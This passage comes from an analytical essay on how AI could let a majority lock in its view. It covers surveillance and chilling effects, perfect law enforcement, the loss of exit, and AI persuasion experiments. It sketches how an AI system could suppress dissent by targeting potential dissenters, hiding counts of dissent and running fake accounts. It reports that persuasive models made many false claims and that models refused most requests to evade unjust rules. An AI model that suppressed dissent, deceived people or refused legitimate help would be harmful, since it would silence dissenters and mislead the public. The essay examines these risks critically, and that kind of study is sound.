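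An AI system serving the 70% could keep dissent from spreading without changing anyone's mind. If Centola's 25% applied to the country of 10 million, 2.5 million of the 3 million dissenters would have to act consistently on their view to change the majority's. The system could prevent this by frightening or discouraging a little over 500,000 of them, about one in six. The threshold for a moral question could be very different, and the system would have to estimate it.

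The system would also need to know who was likely to act first, who would follow them, and who their friends were. Because people sometimes act on impulse, it would have to deal with each outburst before many people saw it. Hiding how many people dissent might be easier. In Kuran's model, people respond to how much open dissent they expect, so a news feed that hid other dissenters would keep many of them quiet. It would also deny them the single ally who made such a difference in Asch's experiment. The system could add false voices as well. Centola and colleagues mention China's "50 Cent Party", people whom the government reportedly rewards for steering online discussion away from grievances while posing as ordinary users. An AI system could run far more such accounts and keep them all consistent.

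Dissenters could use some of the same methods. Chenoweth's laboratory has been studying whether AI tools can help movements identify which of a government's supporters are most likely to desert it.

To do all this well, the system would need data on what people privately think, which might show that the majority no longer exists. Suppose 2.5 million of the 7 million supporters have changed their minds but still say what their neighbours expect to hear. The policy would then have 5.5 million private opponents and 4.5 million supporters. A system aligned to publicly stated preferences would keep enforcing the policy, while one meant to do what most people actually want would have to stop, or at least tell them the true count.

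Telling people how many others share their view can change their behaviour quickly. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed about 500 married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. Most privately supported women working outside the home, but they underestimated how many other men did. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of them the true level of support, and 32% of these men signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. The men risked little by signing up, so people who feared punishment might respond less.

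A country with secret ballots can already discover a hidden majority if someone puts the question to a vote. An AI system could do this continuously and on every question, but its controllers would have to let it publish results that might remove them from power. If people knew that the system was reading their private messages, they might falsify their preferences there too, which would make its count unreliable.

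## Surveillance and the fear of speaking

Before a minority view can spread, the people who hold it need somewhere to say it to each other. The political scientist James Scott used the term "hidden transcript" for what subordinate people say among themselves, out of sight of those with power. One of his examples in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) comes from Mary Livermore, a white governess on a Virginia plantation before the Civil War. When the master beat the daughter of Aggy, the family's enslaved cook, Aggy kept quiet until he had gone. Then she furiously told Livermore that a day of reckoning was coming for white people.

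Scott doubted that Aggy had improvised this speech. He thought enslaved people had developed such ideas together, in their quarters and at secret religious meetings in the woods, where some hung wet blankets to muffle the sound. On his account, a hidden transcript needs a place where the powerful cannot listen and companions who will not inform. People who meet there find out that others share their grievance, and they turn it into an argument. Without such a place, people who hide their views in public (Kuran's preference falsification) might never learn that their neighbours are hiding the same ones.

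Scott thought that people who complain in private also test the limits in small ways, such as poaching or working slowly, and are readier to join in when somebody speaks out. He therefore rejected the view that private complaint only relieves frustration and leaves the powerful safer. He drew mostly on slavery, serfdom and caste, where masters could not be everywhere. The 3 million dissenters in the country of 10 million have legal rights that serfs lacked, but an AI system could listen almost everywhere.

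### Silence and conformity

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or action because they fear surveillance or punishment. The US Supreme Court made the idea prominent in the 1950s and 1960s, when it struck down anti-communist laws that were too broad. In 1978 the legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave what became the standard account, in which people weigh the risk of breaking a vague law and avoid anything it might prohibit.

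Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar at York University in Toronto, argues in his book *Chilling Effects* (2025) that people seldom know the law that well or calculate that carefully. *Book review* (Chen, 2026) illustrates Penney's alternative with a crowded bus stop. No law requires a queue, but people form one, and anyone who stays outside it boards last.

Penney theorizes that people under threat conform as well as fall silent. He told Hendrix (2026), in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, that they often do so without noticing. He draws on experiments on conformity and obedience to identify four things that strengthen the effect: observation, uncertainty, threats aimed at a particular person, and the power of whoever is watching. He also suggests that the tendency evolved because people who defied their group were less likely to survive, though this is much harder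 to test.

People conform to the group they identify with, which may not be the majority. Penney thinks surveillance can therefore make an extreme group more extreme. Among the 3 million dissenters, it might lead people to repeat their own side's slogans more loyally and question them less, but a minority view usually needs some criticism from its own supporters before it can persuade anyone else. Among the 7 million in the majority, the same pressure would discourage people from voicing their first doubts. The dissenters need about 2 million of those people to change sides to become the majority.

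### How strong and how lasting the effects are

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting internet communications on a huge scale. Penney (2016) used the disclosures as a natural experiment in *Chilling Effects*, an earlier article with the same title as the book. He counted monthly visits from January 2012 to August 2014 to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. The subjects came from a list of terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor the media.

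Average monthly views fell from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards, or by 19%. To separate a sudden drop from a gradual trend, Penney fitted the monthly totals to an equation:

views = a + b × (month) + c × (1 after the disclosures, 0 before) + d × (months since the disclosures)

Here c is the immediate change and d is the change in the trend. The immediate drop was 995,085 views, about a third of the total for May 2013. But in two of the months, huge numbers of people had read the article on Hamas because of fighting in Gaza. When Penney left that article out, the drop was 693,617 views, or 24%. Visits to English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15% that month, so he estimates that roughly 10% is left to attribute to surveillance.

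The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Without the Hamas article, views went from rising by 41,421 a month to falling by 26,092 a month, which Penney calls possibly permanent. With it, the trend did not change significantly. His data end 14 months after the disclosures, and his counts for individual articles left out Wikipedia's mobile site, so some of the later decline may reflect readers moving to phones. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, notes that combined mobile and desktop figures go back only to 2015.

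The communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff tested whether reminders of surveillance discourage people from commenting on political news, which is closer to dissent than reading about dirty bombs. Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media* describes the experiment. Participants saw a Facebook post about American airstrikes on Islamic State and said how willing they would be to comment on it. Some had first read a reminder that the government might be monitoring them. The reminder made people who thought their opinion was unpopular less willing to comment, but mainly if they accepted surveillance as necessary.

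In the country of 10 million, the people most like them would be supporters of the majority who trust the AI system and have begun to disagree with it about something. But Stoycheff measured only what people said they would do about a single post and did not follow them afterwards.

A Swiss field experiment offers better evidence on how long such effects last. Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026), in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, sent 827 internet users a short news item every three days for six weeks. Each time, participants had a 70% chance of getting a version that mentioned data collection. The item on abortion, for example, covered either a new ban in American states or, in the data-collection version, women deleting period-tracking apps in case their data gave them away.

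After reading about data collection, people rated their comfort with sharing an opinion online 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale, and the odds that they felt comfortable searching for more information fell by 13%. But participants who received more of these reminders over the six weeks were not reliably less comfortable than those who received fewer, except with searching. Comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points over the study, more than the drop after a single reminder.

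These results probably understate the effect of surveillance itself. Participants already felt watched without any reminder, averaging 3.7 out of 5, and the reminders raised the average by less than 0.1. Festic and colleagues could not compare the participants with people who had never lived under surveillance.

Findings from less free places are mixed. A survey of 484 Turkish users of X, reviewed by Festic and colleagues, found that those who felt more watched were less willing to speak out. In Hong Kong, a survey of 504 people around the time the national security law took effect found no direct fall in political expression. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but that fear led them to guard their privacy better and become more politically active.

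Queen Mary University of London's *AI in surveillance* presents research by Daragh Murray on whether pervasive AI surveillance leads people to change their everyday behaviour. In *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, Murray, Pete Fussey and colleagues (2023) studied the question through qualitative research in Uganda and Zimbabwe. Murray and Fussey then worked on a larger United Nations study, reported in Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*. The study drew on testimony from 152 activists, journalists and human rights defenders in 84 countries, all of them targets of digital surveillance. The effects it describes range from drastic ones, such as avoiding gatherings, cutting off contacts or giving up the internet, to milder ones, such as switching to encrypted messages or using softer language.

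The testimony is good evidence of what surveillance can do to its targets, but it cannot show how often this happens. It also leaves out people who never became activists because they were afraid.

Surveillance has mostly modest measured effects on ordinary citizens who have no particular reason to expect trouble, but these effects could still matter near a tipping point. For the country of 10 million, Centola's 25% threshold implies that discouraging one dissenter in six, or about 17%, would stop a movement. A 24% reduction would therefore be enough, but a 10% reduction would not. This assumes that surveillance deters people from acting as much as it deterred them from reading Wikipedia, which nobody has shown.

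### What AI changes about watching

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and as many as 189,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million. That was one staff member for every 180 people and one informer for every 87. At the same rate, the country of 10 million would need about 55,000 staff and 115,000 informers, and the staff would spend much of their time reading the informers' reports.

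AI could do most of the reading. If each of the 10 million people wrote 2,000 words a day in messages and posts, and an AI model could read a million words for 20 cents, reading everything would cost $4,000 a day, or about 15 cents per person per year. Collecting the messages and acting on them would each cost more.

Linking one record to another is also becoming easier. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, explains how US federal agencies can legally buy data that ties an anonymous social media account to a real name. Connecting the account to a shop once for a discount may be enough to create that link. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that intelligence agencies can probably use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships and predict movements, but keep almost all of this secret.

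On Penney's theory, individual attention should chill people more than a general awareness of surveillance. The Stasi could follow only some people closely, so many East Germans could reasonably hope that they were not interesting enough to be watched. An AI system could keep a file on everyone and read it. In Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026), Penney and the security expert Bruce Schneier compare such systems to speed cameras for every kind of rule, with instant fines. Even if not every offence were punished, a polite note telling someone that the system had detected their remark might make them more careful.

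East Germany's government fell even though the Stasi knew who the dissidents were. In June 1989 the Stasi counted about 2,500 active members of opposition groups, and it had infiltrated many of those groups. That autumn hundreds of thousands of people marched, most of whom had never belonged to an opposition group. The Stasi's files on organisers did not show how many others would follow them. An AI system that read everyone's messages might estimate this better, at least until people learned to be careful in their messages too.

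Police already monitor lawful political speech. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) reports on a confidential bulletin from an intelligence centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department. The centre's analysts had reviewed social media posts opposing AI data centres and concluded that violent extremists were probably interested in attacking the buildings. They listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as a sign of risk, although the First Amendment protects speech and peaceful protest. Their examples included a Facebook meme and references to the fictional revolt against machines in the novel *Dune*. They admitted having no specific information about any planned attack in the area, but still sent the bulletin to police agencies around the country.

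This kind of monitoring does not require AI. Penney described to Hendrix another tactic that does not require it, in which US immigration agents tell protesters that they are now in a database. Penney thinks the threat can work whether or not the database exists.

### The calibration dilemma

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that mistakes like the one about *Dune* limit what AI can do for an autocrat. A system that predicts who is dangerous has to score people, and somebody must decide how high a score counts as a threat. A low threshold catches more real opponents than a high one, but it also catches many more innocent people, who may turn against the government.

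They call this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma". They argue that more data and better engineering will not remove it, because real threats are rare, people change their behaviour when they know they are being watched, and local officials manipulate the figures their superiors use to judge them.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10 million people are organising against the government. A detector catches 99% of organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

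- Organisers flagged: 0.99 × 1,000 = 990
- Other people flagged: 0.01 × 9,999,000 = 99,990

The police now have a list of 100,980 people, of whom about 1% are organisers. They could raise the threshold until the detector flagged only 0.1% of innocent people, but it might then catch only 60% of organisers. The list would shrink to about 10,600 people, and the detector would miss 400 organisers.

Anastasopoulos and Lian take their main example from China, where local officials enforced strict "zero-covid" lockdowns for nearly three years, partly through phone apps that gave each person a colour-coded health status. Officials in the city of Zhengzhou also used the apps for purposes other than controlling covid. In June 2022 they gave red codes, which restricted movement, to more than 1,300 customers of rural banks, many of whom wanted to protest about frozen deposits.

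In November 2022 a fire in the city of Urumqi killed ten people, and many people in China blamed COVID lockdown barriers for trapping the victims. In the "White Paper" protests that followed, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper. The sheets carried no forbidden words, which made the protests harder to suppress. On 7 December the government lifted most of its COVID controls. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings between tightening and abrupt loosening "threshold whiplash".

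The episode supports their argument only in part. The lockdowns angered people because they confined whole cities, which is a different problem from a detector mistaking innocent people for dissidents. The policy was also damaging the economy. The Communist Party stayed in power, and police later tracked down and detained some of the protesters.

AI could also make the dilemma less severe by reducing the work needed to check each name. If the police ran a second, equally accurate test on the 100,980 people, about 980 organisers and 1,000 others would still be flagged. But this works only if the two tests make different mistakes, and both might misread a sarcastic writer.

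Accuracy matters less if the government's aim is to frighten people. Someone deciding whether to attend a meeting cannot check the detector's error rate, and a 1% chance of being listed by mistake gives even innocent people a reason to stay at home. Anastasopoulos and Lian urge supporters of democracy to challenge what they call the "panopticon bluff", after a prison design in which inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. Explaining how often the system is wrong could weaken the bluff, but it may not reassure people who could be wrongly flagged.

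### Who bears the false alarms

False alarms endanger an autocrat because they can turn loyal or indifferent people into opponents. A majority might avoid much of that danger if most false alarms fell on people who already opposed it. Suppose the detector treats criticism of the majority's policy as a warning sign, so that 90% of the 99,990 false alarms fall on the 3 million dissenters. About one dissenter in 33 would be on the list by mistake, compared with one supporter in 700. A supporter with 150 acquaintances, all fellow supporters, would have only about a one-in-five chance of knowing anyone listed by mistake. Many supporters might conclude that the list was accurate and that the other side was full of dangerous people.

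A majority can also miss more of its opponents without losing power. An autocrat may fall if a few hundred organisers go undetected, but a government with 70% support would probably still win the next election. It could set a low threshold for flagging known dissenters and a high one for everyone else, and face much less pressure to change either threshold than China's government did in 2022.

This arrangement would not keep the majority from losing members. To detect converts early, the system would have to watch the 7 million as closely as the 3 million and treat much fainter signs as suspicious. More of the false alarms would then involve loyal supporters, who could vote to turn the system off.

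The 70% are also a majority on only one question. If ten questions each split the country 70/30, and people's answers were independent, only 2.8% of the population would be in the majority on all ten. Real opinions tend to be correlated, so the true share would be higher. But a system that looked for dissent on every question would still find it among many of the people who had voted for the surveillance.

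## Complete law enforcement and the loss of exit

A country could protect free speech completely and still make it very hard for a minority view to win. Some people have changed majority opinion by breaking laws, others by refusing to enforce them, and others by moving somewhere with different laws. Suppose an AI system caught every offence, replaced the officials who might refuse to enforce the law, and applied the same rules everywhere. The 3 million dissenters could still speak freely, but they would have few other ways to change majority opinion.

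### The argument from lawbreaking

In *We Should All Have Something To Hide* (2013), the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike argued that voters could not have come to accept certain practices if the police had caught every offender. Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage that year, but its sodomy law had stood until 2001. Colorado and Washington had just legalised marijuana, and Marlinspike asked how voters could have come to support that if no one in their state had ever tried it.

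Marlinspike doubts that free speech could have made up for this. He argues that people's desires come largely from their experiences, and that hearing about another way of life seldom changes what they want.

Schneier, in *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression* (2018), describes the same process in stages. A few people try something forbidden in private and find it harmless. The practice becomes common, most people stop thinking it wrong, and then legislators legalize it. He suggests that Prohibition might still be in force if police in the 1920s had had modern surveillance, because they could have found the speakeasies and stopped people from sharing recipes for spirits.

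The future both men imagined now looks more feasible. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that governments have always enforced laws partially because officials have limited time and attention, and that AI agents could for the first time find and penalise even the smallest offences.

The argument has three premises:

1. Some good changes in the law came about because people had tried or seen the forbidden practice.
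2. They could do so only because many offenders got away with it.
3. Complete enforcement would have stopped them.

Premise 1 is true of only some changes. Many countries abolished the death penalty without anyone first having to break a law, and lawyers persuaded Illinois to repeal its sodomy law. In other cases, officials learned from leaving offenders alone. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, gives the example of blasphemy laws, which many Western countries stopped enforcing in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed. He compares lawbreaking to genetic mutations, most of which do no good but which give a species the variation it needs to adapt.

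Premise 2 leaves out other sources of evidence. Voters in Colorado could look at the Netherlands, which had tolerated small-scale cannabis sales since the 1970s. A government can also license a trial. Switzerland began prescribing heroin to addicted people in 1994, studied the results, and made the programme permanent after a referendum in 2008. But the Swiss acted after crowds had injected heroin openly in a Zurich park for years. A trial also needs the majority's permission, which is much less likely for practices the majority considers wicked than for those it considers risky. No American state in 1950 would have licensed a trial of same-sex relationships.

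Premise 3 is fairly secure for private habits, and enforcement would not have to be complete. If each use gave the police a 1% chance of catching a weekly marijuana smoker, they would catch about 41% of such smokers within a year. With a 10% chance, they would catch more than 99%.

Civil disobedience is different, because people who break a law in public usually expect the police to notice. When Rosa Parks refused to give up her bus seat in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955, her arrest set off a boycott that lasted more than a year. Perfect detection would have changed nothing, but prevention might have. If a ticketing system had refused to let Parks board unless a seat was free at the back, there would have been no arrest to protest against. Custers describes technology that makes an offence impossible, such as software that stops drones from flying near airports. In *Lecture I* (2024), the philosopher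 Seth Lazar observes that people can always disobey a law if they accept the consequences, whereas a system that acts in advance can take away that choice unnoticed.

### Whether strict enforcement would backfire

President Ulysses Grant said in 1869 that he knew no better way to get a bad law repealed than to enforce it strictly. Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement* describes a modern version of this argument, in which frustration with perfectly enforced bad laws pushes legislators to write better ones.

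This reply is a good answer to Schneier's example. Millions of American voters remembered drinking legally, and a police force that caught all of them would have made them furious, but it would also have ended the smuggling and gang violence that helped to discredit Prohibition. The reply fails for laws that inconvenience only a minority. If a law forbids something that only the 3 million want to do, the other 7 million can enforce it perfectly for a century without being frustrated by it.

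Leaving room for lawbreaking also harms people. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should follow, points out that most lawbreaking is fraud, theft, bribery and intimidation at other people's expense, rather than civil disobedience. American police solve little more than half of murders and about one burglary in seven. Poor enforcement has often hurt minorities in particular. Lynch mobs in the South could kill Black Americans because they knew nobody would punish them, and the mob that burned abolitionist pamphlets in Charleston also broke the law.

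A government could try to enforce laws against violence and theft completely and be lenient about victimless offences. This would keep most of what Marlinspike wants and do much less harm than enforcing every law incompletely. But the majority decides who counts as a victim. Slaveholders regarded an escape as the theft of their property, so under this rule a system built on their view would have pursued every runaway.

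### Jurors and soldiers who refused

Majorities have usually needed other people to carry out the laws they pass. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made it a federal crime to help someone escape from slavery. Shadrach Minkins had escaped from slavery in Virginia, and in February 1851 a crowd rescued him from a Boston courtroom. Prosecutors put several of the rescuers on trial, but no jury convicted any of them. Some Northern juries did convict helpers in other cases, and juries could not protect accused runaways at all, because the Act gave them no jury trial. Federal commissioners sent most of them back.

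Juries give a minority unusual power when verdicts must be unanimous. In the country of 10 million, only 1.4% of randomly chosen 12-person juries would consist entirely of majority supporters (0.7^12). Even if only one dissenter in ten were willing to hold out against a conviction, about 31% of juries would include such a person. Replacing juries with an AI judge that ruled as the majority wished would eliminate the chance of a holdout.

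Discretion can also have cruel results. In 1955 an all-white Mississippi jury took about an hour to acquit two men of murdering Emmett Till, a Black 14-year-old. The two men later admitted to a magazine that they had killed him.

Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, past some 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militia. Hospitals had prepared for casualties. Some militia members had failed to report for duty, and three local Communist Party officials had joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. The city's acting party chief asked the leadership in Berlin for instructions, got no answer in time, and ordered his forces to hold back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

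The crowd in Leipzig was far larger than the police had expected, and the leadership in Berlin hesitated. The security forces did not simply mutiny, but their local commanders could not be sure that the men would attack.

Refusing an order often fails to stop it from being carried out. In Beijing that year, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, so the government jailed him and sent the troops in under other officers. In 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in Poland offered to excuse any man who did not want to shoot Jewish civilians. About a dozen of some 500 accepted at once. Others dropped out after the killing began, but most kept shooting.

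AI enforcement would therefore remove a safeguard that was never very reliable but was useful in several ways. Thousands of people in Leipzig could each have disobeyed, whereas copies of one AI model would tend to make the same choice. Soldiers have relatives in the crowd and can tell journalists what they saw. A government can also learn from their reluctance that it has lost support. A developer could train a model to refuse orders to attack peaceful crowds, and the model might refuse more dependably than the men of the police battalion, but in the country of 10 million the government controls the training.

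Current models already refuse many requests, including many from people trying to get around a bad rule. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used an AI model to write 1,290 requests for help breaking rules. Most concerned a rule that was unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or imposed by an illegitimate authority, or one that the user had a good reason to break. In one, a journalist wanted to get around an authoritarian government's censorship. Across 18 versions of leading models, the AI declined to help with 75.4% of these requests. When helping required no dangerous information, it still declined 59.6% of the time.

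The models helped with 24.6% of requests to evade bad rules but only 4.2% of requests to evade sound ones. An AI grader found that they discussed whether the rule deserved obedience in more than half of their refusals, though human reviewers thought the grader was too generous in crediting them with this. The experiment did not test whether the same models would refuse to help a government enforce a bad rule.

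### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies can also refuse to allow some government uses of their models. Since March 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used a special version of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

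In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained why Anthropic, which he heads, did not think legality was enough of a limit. The government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He also argued that fully autonomous weapons could not be relied on to show the judgment that professional troops exercise every day.

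*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts a meeting on 24 February between Amodei and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary. Hegseth said the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over it. Three days later, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government, and barred defense contractors from doing business with it.

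Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts have disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, though she said the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted that overly constrained AI models might shut down during military operations.

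On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal against Lin's ruling.

One democratic objection to Anthropic's position is that voters did not elect the company. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. In the country of 10 million, the 70% could make the same objection to a company that would not help them watch the 30%. But jurors who refuse to convict and soldiers who refuse orders are not elected to overrule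 the government either, and dissenters have sometimes depended on them.

The dispute also shows how little one company's refusal can achieve. The district court found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. The company could not directly see how the department used Claude, and it had no technical means of enforcing its terms. Such a refusal works only while the customer honours the contract, and only if competitors also refuse. If a government can also punish the first company that refuses, the others have less reason to do the same.

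### Leaving and living apart

People who cannot change a rule or avoid its enforcement may still be able to leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a bad situation, exit and voice. Exit means leaving, as when a customer switches shops or a citizen emigrates. Voice means speaking up to change the situation. The possibility of exit can make voice more effective, because people tend to listen to a complaint from someone who might otherwise leave.

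Religious minorities have often survived by leaving. Germantown's early settlers included Quakers and Mennonites who had faced persecution in Europe, so the 1688 petition against slavery came from a community that emigration had made possible. Emigrants do not always grant others the freedom of worship they sought for themselves. Puritans who had left England to worship in their own way hanged four Quakers in Boston between 1659 and 1661.

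Other minorities live apart without leaving the country. The Amish, a Christian group who limit their use of modern technology, have grown from about 5,000 people in the United States in 1900 to about 400,000 today. They needed an exemption from the majority's rules to live this way. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16, and in the 1960s a court fined three fathers, from Amish and related Mennonite churches, $5 each for keeping their children at home after the eighth grade. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled for the fathers on grounds of religious freedom. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the court had not asked all the children what they wanted.

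The Amish preserve a different way of life that outsiders can see, but they rarely try to convert anyone, so they are better evidence that a minority can survive than that it can change a majority. Douglas's objection also matters, because a community that protects its members from the majority may also make it hard for them to leave.

AI could close these exits without physically stopping anyone from leaving. Even the Amish buy land, sell milk and go to hospitals. If one AI system decided who could do each of these things and always applied the majority's conditions, there would be nowhere to live apart.

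Dissenters could also be shut out by accident. Suppose a landlord has a 50% chance of rejecting a known dissenter. If ten landlords decide independently, the chance that all ten say no is about one in a thousand. If all ten use the same AI system, and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is one in two. The same would apply to banks and employers.

Dissenters could still leave the country of 10 million for a neighbouring one, unless its government turned them away or sent them back. In the United States, for example, the Fugitive Slave Act let slaveholders reclaim people who had escaped to free states. Thousands of Black Americans then moved on to Canada, where the Act did not apply. A world government would remove every such refuge, and neighbouring countries could remove most of them by using the same AI system and sharing its records.

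### When leaving weakens dissent

Hirschman did not think easier exit always helped. He had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though customers could send their goods by truck. The customers who cared most about good service were the first to switch, so the railways lost the people who would have complained loudest.

East Germany lost many of its critics in the same way. About 2.7 million people left for the West before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Later the government expelled prominent dissidents, and West Germany paid it to release more than 30,000 political prisoners. In a 1993 essay, Hirschman argued that these departures helped explain why East Germany had a weaker opposition than Poland, whose dissidents had no second Polish state to go to.

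In 1989 exit had the opposite effect. Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. Their departure alarmed those who remained and showed them how many others were unhappy. Some marchers in Leipzig chanted "We're staying here." The sociologists Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim later compared East German districts and found that departures encouraged protest up to a point, then weakened it.

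A majority that wanted to rule permanently might therefore let dissenters emigrate, and could even pay them to go. If 1 million of the 3 million dissenters left, the remaining 2 million would make up 22% of the population instead of 30%. That would put them below the 25% at which minorities began to win in Centola's experiment, though nobody knows the threshold for a moral question.

Emigration used to deprive countries of workers they needed. East Germany built the Berlin Wall partly because it was losing doctors and engineers. If AI did most of the dissenters' work, the majority of 7 million could let them leave with little loss, so threatening to leave would win few concessions. Dissenters could still try to persuade people at home from abroad, as Khomeini did in exile, if the AI system let their messages through.

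## How far AI can change dissenters' minds

Surveillance, strict enforcement and closed exits would stop dissenters from acting on their opinions. A majority could also use AI to try to change those opinions. It would need to convert only enough of the 3 million dissenters in the country of 10 million to bring the rest below their tipping point.

In experiments, a single conversation with an AI model often shifts people's political opinions by several points on a 100-point scale, and sometimes by much more. Most of the shift fades within months, and few people have such conversations outside experiments.

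### What one conversation can do

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated how far they agreed with a political statement, from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it with a model instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted ratings by an average of 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people 41% further than reading a 200-word message it had written.

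Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with ten times the training compute adding about 1.6 points. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. Instructions had a larger effect: models told to rely on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

Post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to produce text, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. In one method, the researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change someone's mind, then used its predictions to select the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. This made a small open model, one that can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

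The most persuasive models filled their replies with checkable claims, many of which were wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, which suggests the errors were a by-product of making so many claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model combining all the best methods would shift people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. These figures measure movement along a scale, not the share of people who changed sides. Someone who moved 26 points, from 20 to 46, would still disagree.

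AI's reliance on facts could limit how far it can change minds in a moral dispute. Two people may disagree about assisted dying because one overestimates how often relatives pressure patients, and a well-informed model could correct that. But they may also agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a doctor should ever help someone die. In the same experiment, models told to reframe an issue in terms of the listener's moral values were less persuasive than models given no particular strategy.

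*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports on a companion study in *Nature* that tested chatbots arguing for candidates in national elections. In a test of more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 presidential election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. They became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

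Americans probably moved less because they had already heard a lot about both candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the effect was also in double digits for a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, which most voters had presumably thought about less. People who have held an unpopular moral view for years may be more like the Americans choosing between Trump and Harris. The chatbots also slightly strengthened the views of people who already agreed with them, according to *Artificial intelligence* (Nature Asia, 2025), so a majority could use them to keep doubting supporters.

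### How long the change lasts

The best evidence of a lasting change comes from an earlier experiment on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of messages. In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group that discussed something else with the model. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. The researchers questioned participants in the first study again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the conversation.

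In 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the article. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had put stray rows into the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026 and reported the same main result, a fall of about 20% in conspiracy belief that lasted two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the finding in two independent experiments.

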